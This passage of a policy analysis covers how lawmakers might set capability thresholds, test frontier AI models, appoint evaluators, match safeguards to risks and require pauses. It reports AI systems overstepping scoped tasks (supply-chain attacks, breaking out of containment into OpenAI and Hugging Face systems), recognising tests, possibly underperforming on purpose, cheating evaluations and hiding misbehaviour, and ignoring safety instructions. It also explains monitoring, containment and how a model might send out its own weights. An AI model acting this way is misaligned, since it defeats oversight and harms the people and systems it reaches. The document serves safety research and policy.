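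These results are striking, but the models had advantages. A mistake in the setup let them reach protected internal systems from the start, no security team was watching, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that a model can work out its own attack on an undefended but well-configured network, though it is weaker evidence that a model has crossed a threshold that requires attacks on defended real-world targets.

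Tests on real software are a closer proxy. OpenAI rated Astra Critical partly because the model linked several exploits to escape a browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Yet *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the challenges in the top category, Elite, when tested on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. A law triggered by solving an Elite challenge would therefore not have applied to Astra, even though OpenAI itself rated the model Critical.

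In biology, a model's score on written questions may be a poor guide to how much it can help with laboratory work. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the model's results on longer practical tasks carried out by computer were less conclusive. Researchers came closer to the real task in a randomised trial with 153 novices, using AI models from mid-2025. Of the novices who had AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the full set of laboratory tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. Newer models might do better. Because a trial takes months, the models tested are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

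AISI breaks autonomous replication into smaller subtasks, and reports that success on these rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But to replicate, a model would have to complete every stage. If there were four stages and it had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that AISI saw these early signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model tried to replicate spontaneously.

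Whether a model would do something unasked is a separate question from whether it can. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations that tested whether models given a security test with a limited scope would go beyond it. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (compromising software that others rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval.

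The result depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. In an earlier set of AISI simulations, Astra's figure was 60 of 499 samples, but it fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly forbade using the internet, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A developer could therefore report 12 per cent or 0.4 per cent for the same model. For a trigger based on behaviour, testers should use instructions at least as vague as those real users give.

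### How much ten runs can prove

Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.26. A model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would therefore fail all ten attempts in about one test out of twenty. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten failures establish only that the success rate is below about 26 per cent.

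Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 successes to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. If the true rate had not changed, a rise at least that large would occur nearly one time in five. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are much more informative, because they imply a true rate of at least 78 per cent under the same conditions. The biology trial was also small. Its percentages correspond to about four successful people with AI help and five without, so AI help could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it.

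An attacker may need to succeed only once. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail all ten runs of a test about 60 per cent of the time, but an attacker who ran it 50 times would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, testers would need 59 failures in a row, and to show that it is below 1 per cent they would need 299. At $168 a run, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, but human trials are much harder to enlarge.

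This asymmetry explains why developers say that they "cannot rule out" a capability. A few well-documented successes can establish that a model has it, as with Astra's browser exploit, while a long series of failures only lowers the highest plausible rate. What happens in between depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a rule sets the line at a success rate of 20 per cent on a given test:

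| Test result | True success rates that fit | Does the duty apply if the regulator must prove the capability? | Does it apply if the developer must rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% | No | Yes |
| 0 of 14 | Up to 19% | No | No |
| 3 of 10 | About 7% to 65% | No | Yes |
| 12 of 12 | At least 78% | Yes | Yes |

If the regulator must prove that a model has the capability, a developer benefits from running few tests, because a small sample rarely proves anything. If the developer must instead prove that the capability is absent, uncertainty counts against the developer. After the model has failed a test ten times, the developer can escape the duty only by running the test at least four more times and having the model fail each time.

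The reversal doesn't solve the problem of weak elicitation. Fourteen half-hearted attempts would count the same in the arithmetic as fourteen serious ones, so the developer should also have to show that skilled people tried hard to make the model succeed. In 2024, AISI published a template for the part of a safety case arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. As models improve, fewer developers will be able to make that argument honestly. A reversed burden could then apply to nearly every new frontier model. The tests would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the dispute would move to whether the safeguards are adequate.

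### The margin below the threshold

Because tests underestimate ability and models improve between tests, a developer should respond before a measured score reaches the threshold. The size of this safety margin should depend on how often the developer tests. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. At that pace, the length would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between tests held six months apart. A developer that wants to act before a model can complete ten-hour tasks should therefore respond when the measured length reaches about six hours. AISI has since found that the doubling has become faster. If the length doubles every four months, the developer should respond at about three and a half hours. These figures don't allow for weak elicitation, which would require responding even earlier.

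The margin needs to be larger for long attacks. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90 per cent of the time will complete all 32 in only about 3 per cent of attempts, so ten runs would probably show no success. At 98 per cent per step, it would complete them all about half the time. These figures are only illustrative, because the steps of a real attack aren't independent and a model can often recover from a mistake. But a modest improvement can take a model from apparent failure to frequent success within one round of testing. A warning level based on how many steps the model completes would give more notice than one based on complete attacks.

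### When models recognise, cheat or outgrow the tests

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Hiding a test from a model is difficult. When AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), the agent identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

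A model that recognises a test of its abilities might deliberately underperform. In a test of its behaviour, it might act more carefully than usual, or more recklessly because it knows that no real system is at risk. AISI named this as the main limitation of its supply-chain simulations, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 29.2 per cent. Running the simulation more often wouldn't remove this uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

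METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about how it was being evaluated. It also cheated and concealed misbehaviour, fairly openly. METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment. If future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could therefore be wrong to treat a clean test record as proof of safety.

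Cheating can also make the score itself meaningless. METR's time-horizon test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. For instance, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. METR got three very different results depending on how it treated the cheating:

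| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. If a law set its line at 24 hours, the choice of scoring method would decide whether Sol had crossed it. Counting a cheat as a failure seems particularly odd for cyber capabilities, because a model that breaks into the system grading its work has shown some of the ability being tested. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a rule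 should specify in advance how to score it.

Even if a model is honest, a test can be too easy to measure its full capability. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. A test that every new model passes can still show that a model has reached a given level, but not how far one model exceeds another or whether a higher threshold is near. The technical body that chooses a law's tests would need to have harder ones ready before the current ones become too easy, which is expensive when a test that takes five months to build can be solved in an afternoon.

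### The incentive not to look

If finding a dangerous capability creates expensive duties, a company has a reason not to find it. It might skip the test, run it after release, or stop after ten runs when sixty would give a clear answer. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model in 2025 without mentioning any safety tests in the accompanying documents. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders couldn't tell. V3.2 was probably not dangerous, but a company could release a dangerous model in the same way.

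To remove any advantage from skipping tests, a law could require them for every model above a compute threshold and treat an untested model as though it had crossed the capability threshold. A developer could still test badly, and a regulator can't easily detect this from the final score. The regulator also needs the number of attempts, the time allowed and the full records of what the model did.

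Staff are often the only people who know that a company cut a test short, so they need protection if they report it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. Whoever is right, protecting only reports to regulators would leave out conversations with approved evaluators, who are best able to judge the information.

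Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to avoid bad news, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies provide access and free use of their models. It's unclear whether enough organisations could afford to work without payment if testing became compulsory.

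### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that such teams should check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. In principle, this solves several problems with outside testing, because an embedded team can see which tests the company decided not to run and compare what a model does in a test with what it does in everyday internal use. There is already some evidence that closer access uncovers problems. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar METR exercise at Anthropic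 in March 2026 also found several.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and named the consultancy Accenture as the first. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio is also working with the company as an evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they examine, which is a sensible minimum. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would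 not meet.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They receive access to "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

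Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an outside evaluator's reporting depends on its contract. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

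He seems to be right about that, and there is a further gap for capability triggers. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four organisations is responsible for checking OpenAI's decisions about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, although outside testers such as AISI and Irregular provide some evidence on that. Neither company has given its embedded evaluators the power to make the finding themselves.

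Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work for a regulator that the bank did not choose, while AI companies select their own evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may see and publish. A law could close much of this gap by having a public body appoint the evaluators, paying them from a levy on all developers, and requiring them to tell the regulator directly when they think a company can no longer rule out a capability.

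## Matching safeguards to the capability found

A rule must specify which protections are required when a model crosses a threshold, and the protections needed depend on how the harm would happen. For example, filters that keep a novice from getting help with a pathogen don't stop a thief from copying the model's weights.

Most companies' policies cover the main safeguards but describe them loosely. In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve policies included measures against misuse of a released model, and all except Naver's included protection for the weights. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards rather than specifying them in advance. The median score for how companies would treat the risks they found was 21 per cent, while a policy that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored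 54 per cent. The study scored only written policies, so the companies' actual protections could be better or worse.

### What each safeguard protects against

Weight security protects the model itself from theft. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a widely used scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations.

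One useful measure is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits a second, which gives security staff time to notice. The same limit would slow down a model that tried to send out its own weights.

Insiders are harder to stop because their work requires access. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a former Google engineer was convicted in January of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Neither case, as reported, involved weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin considers it "entirely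 possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. The theft is only a suspicion, but level 3 defences wouldn't be enough to rule it out.

Refusal training and classifiers are safeguards against users who ask for harmful help. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines certain requests. A classifier is a separate program that checks the request or the answer and can block it. Using both helps because a classifier may still catch a prompt that gets around the refusal training.

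Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier can block far more innocent requests than harmful ones. Suppose a company receives ten million requests a day, and ten of them are for serious help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would block about 10,000 innocent requests a day. The company can tolerate this if the blocked subject is narrow and few people have a legitimate need for it. Otherwise it will be tempted to loosen the filter.

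Under vetted access, a company checks who users are and what they need, then loosens the filter only for those it approves. Criminals can still steal an approved user's account, and vetting assesses the user's intentions rather than the model's behaviour. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra went beyond a limited security task that a trustworthy customer could have assigned.

Monitoring can catch misuse that no single request reveals, such as an attack split into fifty harmless-looking questions. It needs a person or program with the authority to cut off access, and it has to work before the harm is done. An alert after 30 minutes would probably come in time to interrupt a five-hour attack, but it would come too late to stop a thief from copying a terabyte over the faster of the two connections above.

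Limits on internal deployment control which staff can use a model, for what work and with which tools. METR (2025) includes a developer's own use of its models in the scope of a sample framework. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei has proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Such a wait targets recursive self-improvement, which filtering customers' requests would not affect.

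Containment keeps an agent inside the systems where it is supposed to work. The developer can cut its internet connection, give it passwords that expire quickly, and prevent it from communicating with other agents. Containment matters most when testers have turned the other safeguards off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the Hugging Face incident were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full cyber abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

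### Cyber misuse and autonomous replication

Misuse of a model's cyber capability starts with a request from outside the company. The developer can refuse the request, trace the account and restrict the feature. Autonomous replication might begin during an ordinary coding task from a trusted employee, so there may be no harmful request to refuse.

| Safeguard | Against people who misuse cyber capability | Against a model that replicates by itself |
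|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | Stop many casual attackers, but also block defenders who ask the same things | Of little use if nobody makes a harmful request |
| Vetted access | The main protection for the most dangerous features | Of little use, since the task may come from a trusted user |
| Weight security | Prevents a thief from running the model without its filters | Prevents the model from sending out its own weights |
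| Monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across users' accounts | Looks at what agents do, including during training and internal use |
| Limits on internal deployment | Reduce misuse by staff | Reduce the number of agents with powerful tools and passwords |
| Containment | Needed mainly during tests and for agents with network access | The main protection |

The distinction isn't complete, because a model might use hacking to replicate. What the model copies also matters. If an agent rents a computer and installs only the software that directs its work, it still has to send each question to the developer's servers, and the developer can stop it by closing the account. Once the agent has copied the weights, the developer can no longer stop it this way. A rule on replication should therefore prioritize keeping agents away from the weights and from computers powerful enough to run them.

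Companies' policies are also weakest here. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes safeguards against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies offering research directions instead. A law that told companies to apply their existing safeguards against replication would often require very little of them.

### CB-1 and the restrictions on Astra

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic attaches protections to CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards for the older CBRN-3 threshold, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, are a good example of matching protections to a capability. Classifiers checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of content about such weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. To protect the model's weights,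 it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on outgoing data and two-person approval for access.

Anthropic aimed those security controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This seems defensible for known weapons, because a threshold of this kind mostly concerns people with basic training, and a state able to steal a frontier model's weights could probably make a known weapon without them. It is less defensible for novel weapons, where even a state programme might gain a lot from the model. The required security level should therefore depend on who would benefit from the capability as well as how much damage it could do.

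OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features to a small group. Filters alone would have worked badly because a security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in the same program and show that an attacker could exploit it, and the text of the request often doesn't reveal which of them is asking. A company can avoid some of this guesswork by deciding who gets the feature.

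Restricted release meets only part of OpenAI's own requirement, though. Its Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, requires suitable security during development and other safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level. At the Critical level, those other safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Limiting customers' access to Astra doesn't control what the model might do on OpenAI's own computers, so the company also needed monitoring and containment there.

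The restriction also limits defenders. OpenAI argues that there is a brief "defender's window" in which AI could help people fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools, and it wants defenders to have advanced AI. But if only a small group has access, many of the organisations that need help most are likely to be left out. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the US cybersecurity agency to have enough staff and technology to help protect water systems, hospitals and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A rule on vetted access should probably include a route for such organisations, perhaps through a public agency that runs the model on their behalf.

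### Judging whether the safeguards are enough

The simplest way to judge whether safeguards are adequate is to check them against a list of required measures. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether two people must approve access to the model's weights, or whether a classifier is running. Companies know what to buy and courts know what to look for. But a company can implement every listed measure badly, and attackers will learn to get around measures that everyone knows are compulsory.

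A performance standard instead specifies what the safeguards must withstand. Suppose skilled testers spend 300 hours trying to get past a model's filters and never succeed. If successes occur at a steady average rate, this result shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about one per 100 hours. An equally skilled attacker could still have up to a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 hours. Showing with the same confidence that this chance is below 5 per cent would take about 5,800 hours of testing without a success. A team of 30 could do that in roughly five weeks, which a frontier developer could afford, but it would delay a release.

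Even then, the result applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. Attackers share methods, and a single published trick can make months of testing irrelevant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies keep checking their safeguards after release, since new attacks can make them inadequate even if the model hasn't changed. It also recommends pairing each measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection that becomes compulsory once the sign appears. This works better for classifiers than for weight security, because nobody can test weight security with 5,800 hours of realistic attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

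A safety case can bring all this evidence together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes three arguments that developers can make: the model lacks the dangerous ability, their safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. After a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can't honestly rely on the first argument. If the danger is misuse, the third is not enough either, because the harmful intent comes from the user, so the case depends mostly on the safeguards.

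In September 2026 OpenAI took the position that safety cases should precede further frontier training runs. This extends the idea of a safety case considerably, because there is no finished model to test before a run begins. The developer has to argue from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and the strength of its containment and monitoring. The forecasts could easily be wrong, so a good safety case for training would include points during the run when the developer compares the model with the forecasts, and conditions under which the argument no longer holds.

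A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough" and a sceptical reviewer. All twelve companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a risk limit that is quantified or at least clearly described, a developer can write a persuasive document and then approve it itself. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have licensed outside organisations assess whether a very large developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

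These methods are most useful together. A legislator could require a short list of basic measures, set performance standards for filters and containment, and ask for a safety case explaining why the safeguards as a whole are adequate for the particular model.

### Who decides which safeguards each level requires

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, called for US federal agencies to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. NIST, the government's standards institute, would do this with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would follow the model of the government's existing nuclear hazard classifications and biosafety levels for laboratories. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies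 would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan to implement them.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would test whether each model's safeguards match the risk it poses and protect it from theft and misuse. Their work would be limited to national security, so they would have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

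The proposal has four of the five parts of a good rule: hazard levels, people to check them, required safeguards and a deadline for writing the standards. It does not specify the fifth, which is what happens to a model whose safeguards fall short. It also lets the agencies decide how many levels there are and what each contains. These omissions are reasonable in a short policy document, but a bill based on it would need to settle at least whether examiners can stop a release.

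The case for letting the state set the levels is strong. Two equally dangerous models would need equally good protection, and a company would not lose customers by being more careful than its rivals. Intelligence agencies also know more than companies do about which attackers are likely to target the weights. According to the proposal, courts also find it harder to decide who is liable without common standards. This could soon matter in California, which is suing OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). A court hearing such a case has no official list of which safeguards and monitoring were necessary.

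Several other proposals would also have government set the standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wants binding federal standards for each developer's framework, revised periodically and based on industry practice and government analysis. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has published recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell would have NIST write risk-based standards and would require audits before release to check that developers meet them, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

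The main argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they know their systems and can change a safeguard within days, while a government standard could force them to keep a filter that no longer works. The science is also unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the main requirements of another federal proposal relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. It expected these to take several years to build. Juan Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, prefers flexible, voluntary NIST standards to prescriptive mandates, and warns that different rules in different states would be costly and confusing.

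The agencies may also lack the capacity. The federal centre that tests AI models has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The proposal would draw on much larger organisations, including the national laboratories, but six months is very little time. The agencies could probably produce levels for weight security by then, because RAND's scale gives them a starting point, but levels for loss of control would be much rougher.

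But when developers set their own safeguards, the law can reward vagueness. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company is probably less exposed to fines if it promises "appropriate" security than if it promises two-person approval for every access to the weights, because it would be easier to tell when the specific promise had been broken.

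Some proposals take an intermediate approach. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This gives companies a good reason to join, but certifiers might compete for developers' business by being lenient. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review each model and recommend safeguards, and developers could generally deploy the model only if they carried them out. The safeguards could then fit the model closely, but developers would struggle to plan for requirements they learn about only during the review.

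The state is best placed to decide which attackers a model at each capability level must withstand, and how reliably. It can usually let developers choose the means, as long as someone independent tests the result. The agencies could start with a few rough levels and revise them every six months or so, rather than wait for a complete science of evaluation.

### When the weights are public

Almost everything above assumes that the developer still controls the model. Once a company publishes the weights, every user has the same access as someone who had stolen them, and the company can't recover the copies if testers discover a dangerous capability a month later.

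For open-weight models, the developer has to make the finding and satisfy the rule before publication. Testers should assume that users will remove the refusal training, and should also try training the model further on dangerous material. The safety margin should be wider too, because the developer of an open model has to allow in advance for better tools that people may build for it later, while the developer of a closed model can add safeguards when such tools appear.

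A company can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which makes it harder for users to bring out the capability. This is more promising for biology than for cybersecurity, because a model that can write good software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software. A company could also offer the model through its own servers for several months, watch how people misuse it, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. But at some hazard level, no available safeguard would be adequate after publication, and the rule would have to forbid publishing the weights. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* calls for protecting weights from theft but does not mention companies that publish them.

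A government can still regulate the businesses that host open models. OpenAI wants governments to require these inference providers, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. A host could run classifiers and check its customers much as a developer does. These safeguards would cover people who rent access to a model, but not a criminal group or foreign state that runs the model on its own computers.

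National rules also have little effect on weights published abroad. Mint reports that Irregular found a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations and repeatedly ignored safety instructions in separate tests. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This might protect the agencies from flawed or compromised models, but an attacker could still download the same weights and use them against those agencies.

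## Holding a model back when safeguards are not ready

A developer that finds a dangerous capability before its safeguards are ready has to hold the model back. It can narrow access, delay the release, keep its own staff from using the model, stop training, or withdraw a model that customers already use. These options run roughly from least to most burdensome for the developer, but a more burdensome one doesn't necessarily address the dangers that a less burdensome one does. Stopping training, for example, doesn't stop people from misusing the version already on sale.

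### Five holds and the dangers they leave

| Hold | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrower access** | Misuse by people the company hasn't checked | Misuse by approved users or through stolen accounts; theft of the weights; harmful acts by the model inside the company |
| **Delayed release** | Misuse by any customer | Theft; escape during internal work; use of the model to build a more capable successor |
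| **No internal deployment** | Unauthorised acts by the model during everyday work; faster AI research | Theft of the stored weights; accidents during tests, if these continue |
| **No further training** | New or stronger capabilities | Everything the existing model can already do |
| **Withdrawal of a released model** | Further misuse through the company's own service | Harm already done; copies of stolen or published weights; continued use inside the company |

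A delayed release can look like a complete stop to people outside the company, even if thousands of copies of the model are running inside it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the incident. A long delay also gives the company a capability that outside defenders have not had a chance to prepare for.

A ban on internal deployment is harder to write because the company needs to run the model to find out whether it is safe, so the ban needs an exception for testing. AISI's experience with agents that attacked real targets shows that tests can be dangerous too, so the exception should cover only named tests in a contained environment. An exception for any "safety work" would be much wider, since an engineer who uses the model to find faults in a training system may also make the next model more capable.

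None of the five holds prevents theft by itself. A company that discovers its model needs better security can move the weights to storage with no network connection, or delete them. Holding off before training starts is safer, because there is nothing to steal yet. Anthropic decided in November 2026 to postpone its next model partly for this reason. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

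A rule that stops training also has to define training. Developers usually start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and follow it with reinforcement learning and other methods. If a rule stops only pretraining, a company could use reinforcement learning during the pause to make its existing model better at hacking. A rule aimed at a particular capability should stop every kind of training that could strengthen that capability, while allowing training that only makes the model refuse more or obey its limits better.

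Withdrawal affects customers who may have done nothing wrong. A hospital that uses a model to look for weaknesses in its network would lose that protection at once. The rule could let the company replace the model with an older one, or switch off only the dangerous feature, if this removes the danger. Withdrawal works only while the company controls the weights.

### The promises to pause

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures. Version 2.2, from May 2025, was firmer about training than about release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. For models in use, Anthropic promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

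Version 2.2 also had a competitor clause. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add only a small amount of risk. In that case, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from version 3.0 of the policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records that the company cited collective action problems. Every developer might be willing to stop if the others did, but one that stops alone is at a disadvantage while the rest carry on. This difficulty is real, but a promise to pause matters only when pausing puts the developer at a disadvantage, and Anthropic gave up the promise because of that disadvantage. The change is hard to reconcile with the promise to halt that Anthropic signed in Seoul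 in 2024.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework is stricter on paper. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level if its safeguards are not ready, but the framework does not address withdrawing a model that customers already use. OpenAI also declined to state how strong its containment must be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it the lowest score of the twelve companies on that point for this reason. Outsiders can tell when the halt should begin, but without such a standard they cannot tell when containment is strong enough to end it.

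OpenAI also has a competitor clause, but it is stricter than Anthropic's was because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's minimum still depends on what other companies do, so its safeguards could fall until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful developer. A legislator can avoid this by setting a minimum that stays the same even if a competitor breaks it.

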